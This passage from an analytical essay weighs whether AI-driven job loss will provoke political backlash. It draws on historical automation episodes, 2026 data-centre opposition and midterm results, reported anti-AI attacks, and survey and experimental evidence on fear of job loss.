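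By the time the commission reported in 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent, helped by a large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. The commission concluded that weak demand, not faster automation, had caused most of the earlier unemployment. Some workers still lost their trades, and strong unions bargained over the terms. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers let employers mechanise in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and protected their earnings. New York's newspaper printers went on strike for 114 days from December 1962, partly over automated typesetting. The strike was a form of backlash, but the conflict stayed within ordinary bargaining.

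The scare is weak evidence that people adapt to automation, although it is often cited as proof. The mass unemployment people feared never came, so no one knows how Americans would have reacted to ten years of it. The telephone exchanges are a better test because those jobs did disappear.

### Five conditions, and the cases that don't fit

Five conditions seem to distinguish the job losses that led to backlash from those that did not: the change was fast, the losses were concentrated in certain places, there was someone or something visible to blame, workers lacked other work of similar standing, and they had no lawful way to be heard. The entries below are judgments, and some are debatable.

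| Case | Speed | Concentrated in places | Visible culprit | Similar work available | Lawful voice | Reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luddites | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Little | Very little | Machine breaking |
| Swing riots | About 20 years | Yes | Yes | Little, except near towns | Very little | Arson, machine breaking |
| Telephone exchanges | One night per city, decades nationally | No | Yes | For newcomers, yes; for operators, often not | Vote, but weak union | No revolt |
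| 1960s automation | Gradual | Partly | Yes | Yes, as demand grew | Vote and strong unions | Strikes and bargaining |
| Chinese imports | About ten years | Yes | Yes | Little | Vote, weaker unions | Votes |
| Industrial robots | Gradual | Partly | Hardly | Less than before | Vote, weaker unions | Votes |

The speed of job loss explains backlash less well than one would expect. Caprettini and Voth contrast the rapid loss of threshing work with gradual cases such as telephone operators. But the threshing machine dates from 1786 and had been spreading quickly since about 1810, whereas a telephone exchange switched to automatic dialling in one night. It probably matters more whether jobs disappear faster than people would have left them anyway. Operators usually left within a few years, but farm labourers needed work every winter. Office careers are long, so retirement could absorb a gradual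 cut in staff much better than a fast one.

People can organise more easily when job losses are concentrated in one place. Labourers in a village knew each other and knew which farmer had bought a machine, and a town that loses its factory can elect a different representative. Concentration may be necessary for a riot, but votes can change without it. Anelli and colleagues found distress and dissatisfaction among individuals exposed to automation that didn't show up in regional averages. In Lombardy in 2006, the most and least exposed people differed by more than three percentage points in their probability of supporting the radical right.

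The robot studies also fit poorly with the idea that backlash depends on a visible culprit. A threshing machine stood in a known barn, but few voters in 2016 had seen the robot that affected their town's jobs, and their votes shifted anyway. Politicians can supply a different culprit. In a 2014 survey of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54, cited by Frey and colleagues, 35 per cent named technology as a reason and 32 per cent named jobs going overseas, yet trade dominated the 2016 campaign. Telephone operators did have a visible culprit, a single company whose new equipment did their work, but they did not revolt.

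Blaming AI may not mobilise people the way blaming China did. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom read a made-up political statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic or balanced one lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, from 45 per cent among people who had read nothing. Battiston and colleagues suggest that AI may not polarise voters the way past economic shocks did. However, their respondents answered before AI could do much office work unaided, and most had probably lost nothing to it.

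Price may also affect whom people blame. Magistro and colleagues showed about 8,000 people in four countries descriptions of a firm that automates. Respondents were much more likely to consider the decision fair if prices fell by 20 to 50 per cent, and price affected their judgement more than the number of jobs lost did. Lower prices didn't change which policies they wanted. An insurer that replaces staff and passes the savings on to customers might therefore meet less hostility from the public.

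The availability of other work at similar standing has the strongest support, because the evidence comes from comparing parishes within the same wave of riots as well as different centuries. The German results also fit. The telephone operators are an exception, since many ended up in worse work or none and still didn't revolt. Kurer's routine workers don't fit either, because they kept their jobs and still turned to the populist right. Standing seems to matter separately from income. For example, a 50-year-old lawyer who finds work as a teaching assistant may not consider it a fair exchange.

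Having a lawful way to be heard appears to affect how people react to job loss more than whether they react. The English labourers who took part in the Captain Swing riots of 1830 couldn't vote, and Parliament had done little about earlier workers' petitions against machines. Modern voters with similar grievances use the ballot. The right to organise wasn't enough to prevent riots, though. Unions were illegal when the Luddite attacks began, but Parliament had legalised them by 1830, and the labourers still rioted. The operators also had little say, yet they didn't turn to violence. Unions may affect which party gains. Stanig suspects that their decline helps to explain why distress over automation has benefited the right, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, but in 2021 the team was still collecting the data to test this.

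### How far six cases can support a rule

The table has only six cases, but five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so many different rules would fit the cases equally well, especially when whoever fills in the table already knows how each case ended. The cases also aren't a random sample. Riots leave court records and attract historians, while a trade that disappears quietly may leave only a falling number in a census. A list drawn from famous cases will therefore make backlash to job loss look more common than it is.

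The statistical studies have thousands of observations but cover few episodes. The data on all 9,674 parishes come from one wave of riots in one country, and the American results on robots come from a single pair of elections. The studies provide fairly good evidence that exposed people or places reacted more than others at the time, but they can't show that the same loss would produce the same reaction in another decade, with different parties and different people to blame. The workers were also mostly farm labourers, weavers and factory hands, who had less money and education than the accountants and lawyers AI might displace.

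The cases support a narrower version of the third premise. If AI removes many office jobs within a few years, and the people affected can't find comparable work, some will probably vote differently. Even a shift of about one point, like those in the American studies, can change the result of a close election. Organised violence is much less likely in a country where people who lose their jobs can vote, strike and sue. It is harder to predict whether they would vote against AI, because voters who lost work to robots mostly supported parties that campaigned on other issues.

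## Opposition to AI today and the part professionals might play

Americans have already organised against AI on a large scale, but most of their campaigns aim to stop data centres, and jobs are only part of the reason. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, which matched the total for all of 2025, according to Lichtenberg's *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (2026). In July, New York became the first state to pause construction of large data centres.

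Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

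### Why people oppose data centres

Data centres give opponents of AI something physical to blame in a known place, as threshing machines did for farm labourers. Most of the stated objections are local concerns about electricity bills, water and the environment. In focus groups, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard people describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. When he explained that data centres keep satellite navigation and Netflix running, some replied that those services already seemed to work fine.

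The complaint that nobody works there is about how few jobs the building brings to a town that gives up land and water for it. The town would have this grievance even if AI never replaced any white-collar workers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the same panel that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks AI executives' public warnings about job losses fed this anxiety, though he also says the complaints about bills and water aren't irrational.

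Persily sees little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted to restrict data centres. This is weak evidence that white-collar job loss isn't the main motive. Lichtenberg reports that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI are mainly urban places that leaned left in 2024, so opposition driven by office jobs should be stronger in Democratic areas. A better test would be whether opposition fades when a developer pays for its own power and water. If it does, utility bills were the main problem.

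### The November 2026 elections

AI's effect on the elections for Congress and state governors is harder to judge. Democrats won control of Congress, and groups that spent heavily on pro-AI candidates struggled to get them elected, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans with platforms that included a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

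Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) links defeat to a politician's record on AI. The magazine had scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This doesn't show that their records on AI caused their defeats, because it was a bad year for Republicans in general. If 80 per cent of the Republicans in close races were boosters (an invented figure), we would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. It would be more useful to compare Republicans who had similar districts but different records on AI.

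The same scores suggest that voters had little chance to punish either party over AI and jobs. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but their averages on jobs and the economy were close.

Buchanan's poll put AI last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. These results can both be right, because a voter can care about many issues but rank only one first. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four voters in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. Most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted Republican.

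Some voters who cite "the economy" may also be reacting partly to AI. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator with advertisements about "Data Center Darline", which accused the senator of caring more about the president's data centre than about living costs. A voter persuaded by those advertisements could easily tell a pollster that prices decided their vote. The elections are good evidence that data centres have become a political liability, but we can learn little from them about how people would vote if AI took their jobs.

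### Why parties have campaigned less on jobs

In a petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, 64 per cent of the 3,304 people who read no political message wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. That looks like an opportunity for any party willing to take up the issue, although the messages shown to other participants changed what they wanted from politicians without making them more willing to act.

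The pessimistic message warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. It raised the share of people who gave job losses as a reason for intervention by 12 percentage points, but did not significantly affect their willingness to sign a petition. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because only the optimistic and balanced messages made people less willing to sign, and a party that wanted to stir up opposition would use the pessimistic one.

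Almost 43 per cent of all respondents in the experiment said they would sign one of the three petitions on offer, but only about 3 per cent did. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, which asked for both support for AI and protection for workers. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the messages no longer had any detectable effect on their policy views.

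When the experiment ran in late 2024, parties in all three countries barely mentioned AI. By August 2026, Democratic candidates in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania were advertising against data centres. The experiment also relied on one made-up statement, which is a poor substitute for two years of news, rising bills and nearby construction. The general finding that AI doesn't mobilise people is therefore probably out of date in the United States, at least for data centres.

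It may still be true of jobs, since the campaigns that succeeded in 2026 were largely about costs. Reading any message made the choice of petition less polarised for most people, but more polarised among people whose occupations are highly exposed to AI and among those not in work, education or training. That is a warning, because if AI displaces many office workers, more people will be out of work and those in exposed occupations will have more reason to pay attention. Someone should repeat the experiment, which would cost little compared with an election campaign.

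### Strikes and union demands

Union opposition to AI is much more clearly about jobs. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Pay was the main issue, but they also won a contract that stops studios from requiring writers to use AI. Video-game performers struck from July 2024 until mid-2025, mostly over AI copies of their voices and movements. In both cases, skilled people with a strong union bargained over how employers could use the technology, much as dockworkers and printers did in the 1960s.

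The largest US union federation wants guarantees against AI layoffs. In Michigan, younger union members told Mamo they feared that AI would eliminate the careers they were starting, after they had spent years training and gone into debt. Mamo suggested rules on AI-related layoffs but admitted they would be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to tell when automation caused a job loss. A union can partly avoid that problem by bargaining for a minimum number of staff that applies whatever the reason for a cut.

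Few office workers have a union that could call a strike. Less than 7 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one, and federal labour law doesn't protect supervisors and managers who try to form one. A lack of strikes in accountancy or insurance would therefore be weak evidence of how staff feel about AI.

### Attacks on people and property

A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. Days later, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house and then went to OpenAI's headquarters. Investigators say he had an anti-AI manifesto. He had warned online that the race to build AI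 would probably end in human extinction.

In June, the authorities foiled a plot to attack a martial-arts event at the White House. The US Department of Justice says that opposition to data centres was one of several motives (The National, 2026). In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that protesters had wrecked a laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. Wilkins connects the attack with growing fear of an AI doomsday. In November, a grand jury indicted a man over a bomb at an Arizona electricity substation that serves a data centre (The Phoenix Focal, *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage*, 2026). The target suggests that opposition to data centres was a motive but doesn't establish it, because people attack substations for many reasons.

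Loss of work isn't the main motive in any of these cases where the motive is known, but it is much more prominent online. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies extremism, found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroy people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in online discussions opposing the centres. Posting takes far less commitment than carrying out an attack, so these posts are better evidence of what people resent than of what they will do.

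Local officials face more routine hostility. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Threats should be classed with violence, but an arrest at a meeting may only mean that a resident refused to stop talking. A handful of serious incidents in a year is too few to establish a trend, and the Counter Extremism Project says the two in April don't prove there is a movement.

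### A theory of how AI could lead to violence

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, has proposed a theory to connect such attacks. He argues that AI creates grievances in three areas. In the economy, it can take jobs, concentrate wealth and burden the towns that host data centres. In politics, governments may use it for surveillance or fail to regulate it. In private life, it can weaken communities or harm people directly, for example when a chatbot encourages someone's delusions.

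He thinks these grievances are unusual because of an "accountability gap". Suppose an insurer stops hiring claims clerks because software drafts the letters. A graduate who would have got one of those jobs has suffered a loss, but no manager decided to harm her and the engineers who wrote the software have never heard of her. Someone with a grievance and no obvious person to blame may target a substitute, such as a chief executive, a local councillor or a building. If executives hire bodyguards, an attacker may pick someone easier to reach.

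Veilleux-Lepage also thinks AI is spreading faster than laws, retraining and benefits can adjust. People may then conclude that they have no lawful way to get help, which he considers the most consistent condition for grievance to turn into violence. According to The National, he added at a Washington event in July 2026 that executives make this worse when they describe AI as inevitable and certain to change everything. He supports New York's pause on data centres because it gives officials time to study the effects and answer for them.

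The theory explains why a councillor might be attacked over a technology he didn't build. Its main weakness is that hundreds of millions of people have grievances of this kind and almost none of them attack anyone. Veilleux-Lepage accepts this and says his conditions are necessary for violence but not sufficient. The theory is also hard to disprove, because its three areas cover so much of life that almost any attack related to AI would fit one of them. He built it from historical cases he chose, didn't test it on representative data and doesn't claim to predict when attacks will happen.

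If closed political channels lead to violence, attacks and threats should be rarer where residents can vote on data centres than where officials approve them without a vote. Researchers could test this now that some places have held local ballots, nearly all of which opponents won in November. They would have to allow for the possibility that officials call votes where people are already angriest.

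### Why displaced professionals could be a serious threat to a government

Factory workers who lost their jobs had votes and, in some places, unions. Displaced professionals would also have money, contacts and useful skills. Lawyers can challenge a government in court and draft the law they want instead. Journalists can publicise a grievance, and civil servants can slow down a policy they dislike. Graduates are also more likely to vote than people without degrees.

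Jason Anastasopoulos, a political scientist at the University of Georgia, makes a related argument in an interview with Gultasli, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*. Earlier technologies mostly displaced manual workers, who became an important source of support for populist parties. AI threatens "intellectual work and highly skilled labor", so it could bring professionals into the same revolt against elites. This is plausible, but he offers it as a possibility, not a finding.

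Professionals also have more pay and status to lose. Median pay is $97,000 in the occupations most exposed to AI and $46,000 in the least exposed, according to Morgan Stanley research that Lichtenberg describes. Someone who went from earning the higher median to the lower would lose 53 per cent of their pay, along with a title they may have spent ten years earning. The historian Peter Turchin has long argued that states become unstable when they educate many more people for elite positions than those positions can absorb. A ten-year shortage of junior professional jobs would create that situation even without layoffs.

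Professionals are also less dispersed than they may seem. The US counties most exposed to AI are mainly urban, and Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University calls them the "Wired Belt", after the Rust Belt of declining factory towns. Thousands of displaced office workers in one city could organise more easily than the same number spread across a country.

### Why they might adapt quietly

AI has helped to raise the value of the shares that many professionals own. The best-paid fifth of Americans hold 87 per cent of directly owned shares and mutual funds, and their holdings are worth six times what they earn in a year. Morgan Stanley calculates that a 4 per cent rise in such a household's portfolio offsets a 1 per cent fall in its pay. An older lawyer with these investments could retire early and perhaps profit from the technology that replaced her.

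This protection is limited. By the bank's ratio, a household that lost half its pay would need its portfolio to triple. Households over 55 also hold 79 per cent of the shares, while the clearest shortage of jobs so far is among people in their early twenties. Shares therefore mainly protect professionals closest to retirement and do little for a graduate with debts and no first job.

Other reasons to expect professionals to adapt quietly are stronger. A hiring freeze involves no mass dismissal for people to rally around. A rejected applicant may conclude that she interviewed badly or chose the wrong degree. People who believe that talent and effort earned them their careers may blame themselves when those careers stall. Professionals can also usually find some job, even if a worse one, which leaves them less time and perhaps less inclination to protest.

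The electoral effect could be small too. Many exposed workers live in cities that Democrats already win comfortably, so a shift of a few points there may change primary results but flip few seats in Congress. Robots and Chinese imports, by contrast, moved votes in closely divided states.

The harm so far has also fallen mostly on lower-paid workers. The investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations and found only 11 that were highly exposed, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Real wages in those occupations grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 than in the least exposed ones. The gap was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and was not significant for the highest-paid quarter. If that pattern lasts, clerks and customer-service staff will be the first with a grievance, and they have less influence than lawyers.

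Which of these two accounts is closer to the truth probably depends on how quickly jobs disappear and how old the people losing them are. If firms shrink slowly as people retire, most established professionals will have the means to adjust, and the pressure will come from young graduates who can't start their careers. If firms dismiss large numbers of people in their forties within a few years, many of them will have mortgages, children and too little invested in shares to live on. Even then, riots would be unlikely, because professionals are better at lawsuits and campaigns and have a lot to lose from a criminal record.

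### Immigrants, trade and graduates as targets

Displaced workers may direct their anger at something other than AI. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research which found that political messages about protecting workers are less effective when the threat is automation or AI than when it is immigration or offshoring. Politicians who want displaced accountants' votes therefore have a reason to focus on immigration or offshoring, whatever caused the job losses.

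This has already happened with skilled jobs. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which let US firms hire skilled workers from abroad. In the proclamation, he cited high unemployment among young computer-science graduates and blamed companies that replaced Americans with visa holders. High interest rates, pandemic over-hiring and AI explain those graduates' unemployment at least as plausibly.

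Trade is easy to blame for job losses because firms often automate and move work abroad at the same time. Suppose an insurer cuts 20 letter-drafting jobs in Ohio and creates five in Manila, where staff use AI to produce the same number of letters. Offshoring has moved five of the jobs and software has eliminated 15, but the new office in Manila is easier for the people who lost them to see than the automation.

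Graduates could become targets themselves. A displaced analyst who takes a job managing a shop may push out someone without a degree, who then has reason to resent graduates. Public help could cause similar resentment. If the government paid displaced professionals in proportion to their old salaries, a care worker on $46,000 would pay taxes to support people who had earned twice as much.

Measures against the wrong target wouldn't bring the work back. Visa limits don't stop an insurer from using software to draft letters. A town that blocks a data centre may protect its water supply and electricity bills, but AI running in another state can still replace its accountants.

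## How fear of job loss acts on its own

The fourth premise is that people can react to expected job losses before they happen, or even if they never happen. Two hypothetical countries have ten million workers each. In both, AI displaces 200,000 people in a year, and each of them spends $20,000 a year less, which reduces total spending in each country by $4 billion. In the first country, nearly everyone still in work feels safe. In the second, eight million workers expect to lose their jobs next, and each saves an extra $1,500, which reduces spending by another $12 billion.

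If one more job disappears for every $100,000 of lost spending, the calm country loses another 40,000 jobs and the fearful one another 160,000. AI displaced 200,000 people in each country, so the total loss is 240,000 jobs in the calm country and 360,000 in the fearful one. These numbers are invented, and a central bank could offset some of the difference by cutting interest rates.

Fear would probably also lead students in the second country to avoid accountancy, insurers to put off hiring clerks, and voters to ask for laws against automation. The extra 120,000 lost jobs would be hard to distinguish from displacement by AI in employment statistics, so the fear would appear to have been justified.

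### How many people are afraid

In August 2026, 27 per cent of American workers told the polling firm Gallup that they worried technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year, as Saad reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). The figure was 13 per cent in 2017. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian article on the same poll, reports that graduates worry slightly more than other workers (29 per cent against 25). It reports a larger gap by age, with over a third of workers under 45 worried, compared with about one in five older workers.

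Other polls give figures from 3 to 53 per cent, depending on the question. The highest comes from Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), on a June poll that asked about the respondent or anyone they live with. If 30 per cent of workers are worried, and the worries of people who live together are unrelated, at least one worker is worried in 51 per cent of two-worker households. The household question may also hide differences by age, since parents can worry about their children's jobs.

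Many workers are uneasy about losing their job, but far fewer think it likely. Fortune (2026) reports that 18 per cent of workers told Gallup their job was very or somewhat likely to disappear within five years because of new technology. In most of Gallup's workforce surveys since 2023, only 3 or 4 per cent have considered this very likely.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, instead asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20 per cent. If that were right, AI would displace about 33 million Americans. But a minority with very high estimates pulls the average up, so it is a poor guide to the typical worker. About half of those who don't use AI at work, and 40 per cent of those who do, put their chance below 5 per cent.

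People are much more worried about job losses across their country than about losing their own jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both worries in the United States, and King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) covers them in Britain. Bracha, Hagler and Tang asked American workers about their own job and their industry in *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

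| Survey | Worried about own job | Expect harm more widely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University, US, March 2026 | 30% of workers | 70% expect fewer job opportunities |
| King's College London, UK, April 2026 | 38% of workers | 57% expect widespread unemployment |
| Bracha and colleagues, US, December 2025 | 10% of workers | 60% expect layoffs or fewer workers in their industry |

People who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but don't expect to lose their own aren't necessarily in denial. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, four workers in five could hold both expectations and be right.

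Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth than about its effect on jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Those who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points, but pessimists led by 30 points on whether it would create jobs. People who expect growth without jobs may be harder to win over with good economic news.

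Worry about one's own job and worry about national unemployment also have different sources. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022), a survey of 5,147 people in the United States and Germany in early 2019, found that the two were only weakly related. People's jobs strongly predicted the first but not the second, while in the United States political views predicted both. One would therefore expect worry about one's own job to affect saving and career choices most, and worry about the country to affect votes.

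### Saving and spending

Economists usually expect people who fear a loss of income to save more while they still can. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies this idea to AI and predicts the most extra saving among workers whose jobs are easiest to automate. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their spending before an expected layoff. Luke Pardue of the Aspen Institute described the wider consequence to Marketplace (2025) during a tariff scare, saying that people who feel sure of their jobs spend money, which allows employment to grow.

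A direct test for AI found the opposite of what the theory predicts. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) used surveys from December 2024 and December 2025 that asked workers whether they expected to save a lower share of their earnings in the coming year. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to say yes than similar workers without that fear.

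Some of these workers may already have been short of money. In 2025, people who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before were more likely to expect to save less, and those who also feared AI were even more likely to. The survey was also small. Each wave covered about 1,300 people, and only a tenth of the workers in the 2025 wave were worried about AI, so that year's result is based on at most 130 people. The survey also measures expectations about next year, so a worker who thinks their pay will stop by then could expect to save less while already cutting back.

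Even if worried workers saved more, the effect would be small at the present level of fear. If the 27 per cent of workers who worry, according to Gallup's poll, each saved an extra $1,500, they would spend about $66 billion less, or roughly 0.3 per cent of what American consumers spend in a year. The thought experiment depended on 80 per cent of workers being afraid. It is reasonable to think that fear of AI is holding back spending, but so far there is no good evidence that it is.

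### Careers that people avoid

In the British survey, 30 per cent of university students said they would choose a different subject if they could start again, given the growth of AI, and 12 per cent said they wouldn't go to university. Almost half the public thought young people should prefer vocational and technical careers because these offer better protection from AI. But respondents didn't have to act on their answers. Enrolment figures would be better evidence, though they would need to be compared with figures for subjects that AI threatens less.

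The evidence is similar for people already in work. Gallup found that workers who are more anxious about AI are less satisfied with their jobs, more burnt out and more likely to intend to look for a new job. Anxiety may cause some of this, but unhappy workers may also be more anxious in general. Gallup also found that using AI at work didn't raise anxiety among employees whose managers followed well-structured practices.

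Avoiding a career because of a wrong forecast can do harm. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within about five years. In 2025, American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists. A medical student who avoided radiology because of Hinton's forecast gave up a well-paid career, and if many had done so, patients would have waited longer for their scans.

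A shortage of this kind could even speed up automation. Suppose 1,000 students a year would normally start accountancy courses, but fear puts off 300 of them. If AI eliminates only 100 of 1,000 entry-level jobs, employers have 900 posts and 700 candidates. Some will offer higher pay, but others will buy more software to do the work.

### Hiring that stops early

Employers can act on expectations too, because hiring a beginner is an investment. Suppose an insurer loses $20,000 a year on a trainee for the first two years and gains $15,000 a year for the next four, so it spends $40,000 and gets back $60,000. If the manager sees a 40 per cent chance that software will do the job by the end of the second year, the expected return drops to $36,000, and the insurer doesn't hire anyone. The same is true for any chance above one in three, and the applicant goes without the job even if the software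 never arrives.

Early freezes of this kind might help explain the Danish figures on junior jobs, but the evidence that employers do this is mostly anecdotal. In the British survey, 22 per cent of all employers and 29 per cent of large ones said they had cut roles or reduced hiring because of AI. These figures combine firms whose software already does the work with firms that only expect it to. A follow-up survey could separate them by asking employers who did each task before the freeze and who or what does it now.

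### What voters ask for

Polls provide plenty of evidence that people want the government to act. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce as AI develops. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast.

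Protection also has broad support in Britain. Two thirds of the public want close regulation of AI companies even if it slows development, and 53 per cent support funding retraining with a tax on firms that replace workers with AI. Elena Simperl, who directs the AI institute at King's, concludes that the public wants AI done better, not slower. That seems too simple, since so many people would accept slower development to get regulation.

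Twenty-two per cent of Britons, and a third of university students, think AI will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. This is a prediction about other people, so it doesn't measure anyone's own willingness to riot. It may still matter politically, because a government that expects unrest has a reason to act early.

Polls can't show that fear causes these demands, because people who distrust business may both fear AI and want higher taxes on companies. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers have run experiments that change what some participants believe about automation and then compare their political views with those of the other participants.

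### Experiments that change people's beliefs

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed about 4,300 American workers before ChatGPT existed. On average, the workers put their chance of losing their job to automation within ten years at 35 per cent. About half then saw an estimate for their own occupation, based on workers' guesses in an earlier survey. The estimate was higher than some had guessed and lower than others had.

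Bad news changed people's views more than good news did. Workers who saw a risk at least 50 points above their own guess wanted an average tax rate 4 points higher and a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) more than twice as large. Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. It made them less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election, so frightened workers may not turn their demands into votes.

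Among workers who saw no figure, those who felt no risk wanted an average tax rate below 15 per cent, while those who were certain of losing their jobs wanted about 33 per cent. This gap of more than 18 points is far larger than the experiment's 4-point effect. Some workers probably didn't believe the figure they saw, which would weaken the effect. Even so, much of the link between fear and support for taxes probably has other causes.

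Arntz and colleagues instead tried to reassure some respondents by telling them that new technology also creates jobs and citing a study of several countries in which industrial robots hadn't reduced total employment. This lowered worry about national unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect that would move a person from the middle of the range to a point where about 56 per cent of people worry more. The effect persisted in a follow-up survey.

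The reassuring message had no consistent effect on what people wanted from the government. After reading it, people who were already optimistic about technology wanted less intervention, and neutral people wanted slightly more. Worry about unemployment fell mostly among pessimists, but their policy views stayed the same.

In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 British adults three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). The encouraged group were no more afraid for their own jobs than the rest. They liked AI more and were less keen on government limits on it, yet they moved to the left and supported social programmes more. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people in this group expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about those who wouldn't.

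In an experiment, Aina Gallego and colleagues found that information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing it down, but not for compensating people who lose out. In a series of studies, Baobao Zhang changed people's beliefs about automation without changing their policy preferences.

Differences between the experiments help explain these results. Golin and Rauh gave many people bad news about their own occupation, whereas Arntz and colleagues gave everyone in their main treatment group good news about the economy. A reassuring message can also push optimists and neutral people in opposite directions, so the average hardly moves. The choice of policies matters too, because people who would prefer to ban the technology can't say so in a survey that covers only taxes and benefits.

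These explanations are incomplete, because Zhang also gave people information about their own jobs and still found no effect on their policy views. The studies differed in country, questions and messages, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most. They measured views before AI could do much office work unaided. Together they suggest that fear for one's own job can raise demand for redistribution, but that people can also want more redistribution without that fear.

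### Whether the fear is accurate

Workers may be afraid because they understand the technology. In 2024, Americans put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13 per cent on average, close to the actual rate of 16 per cent. Hartley and colleagues also found that people who use AI more tend to fear it more. Those who use it for an extra ten hours a week perceive a risk 3.2 points higher on average, even compared with similar people in the same broad occupation. Workers who use AI for programming tend to be more afraid than those who use it for writing. The British volunteers did only short reading and writing tasks, which may be why ChatGPT didn't frighten them.

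Bracha and colleagues found that 21 per cent of workers who were neutral about whether AI had made them more productive feared for their jobs, compared with about 6 per cent of those who felt much more productive and about 6 per cent of those who felt no benefit at all. Many of the neutral workers had handed some tasks to AI without gaining much, so they had some reason to worry about how they compared with colleagues.

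However, Hartley and colleagues found no significant rise in layoffs in exposed occupations up to late 2025. They say they can't tell whether workers are wrong about job losses or just early. Workers' longer forecasts have a poor record. According to a commentary in Newsday, Americans' estimates of their chance of losing a job in the next five years have tended to peak just as employment starts to recover. People seem to judge the present fairly well and then assume it will continue.

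Even exaggerated fear can be useful if it leads to low-risk precautions. A clerk who builds up savings and updates her CV loses little if AI never takes her job, and gains a lot if it does. A student who abandons a good degree, or a government that bans useful software, loses much more from a false alarm. Golin and Rauh's results are discouraging because bad news made workers want protection but didn't make them plan to learn anything new.

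Reassuring people about their jobs also carries risks. The message that Arntz and colleagues used relied on research about industrial robots, which is weak evidence about software that can do office work. If a government ran a campaign based on that research and large layoffs followed, people would have good reason to ignore its next message, including one about where to get help. Trust in politicians is already low in the United States, where 67 per cent of adults in the October poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party would do better.

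### Whether the fear will fade

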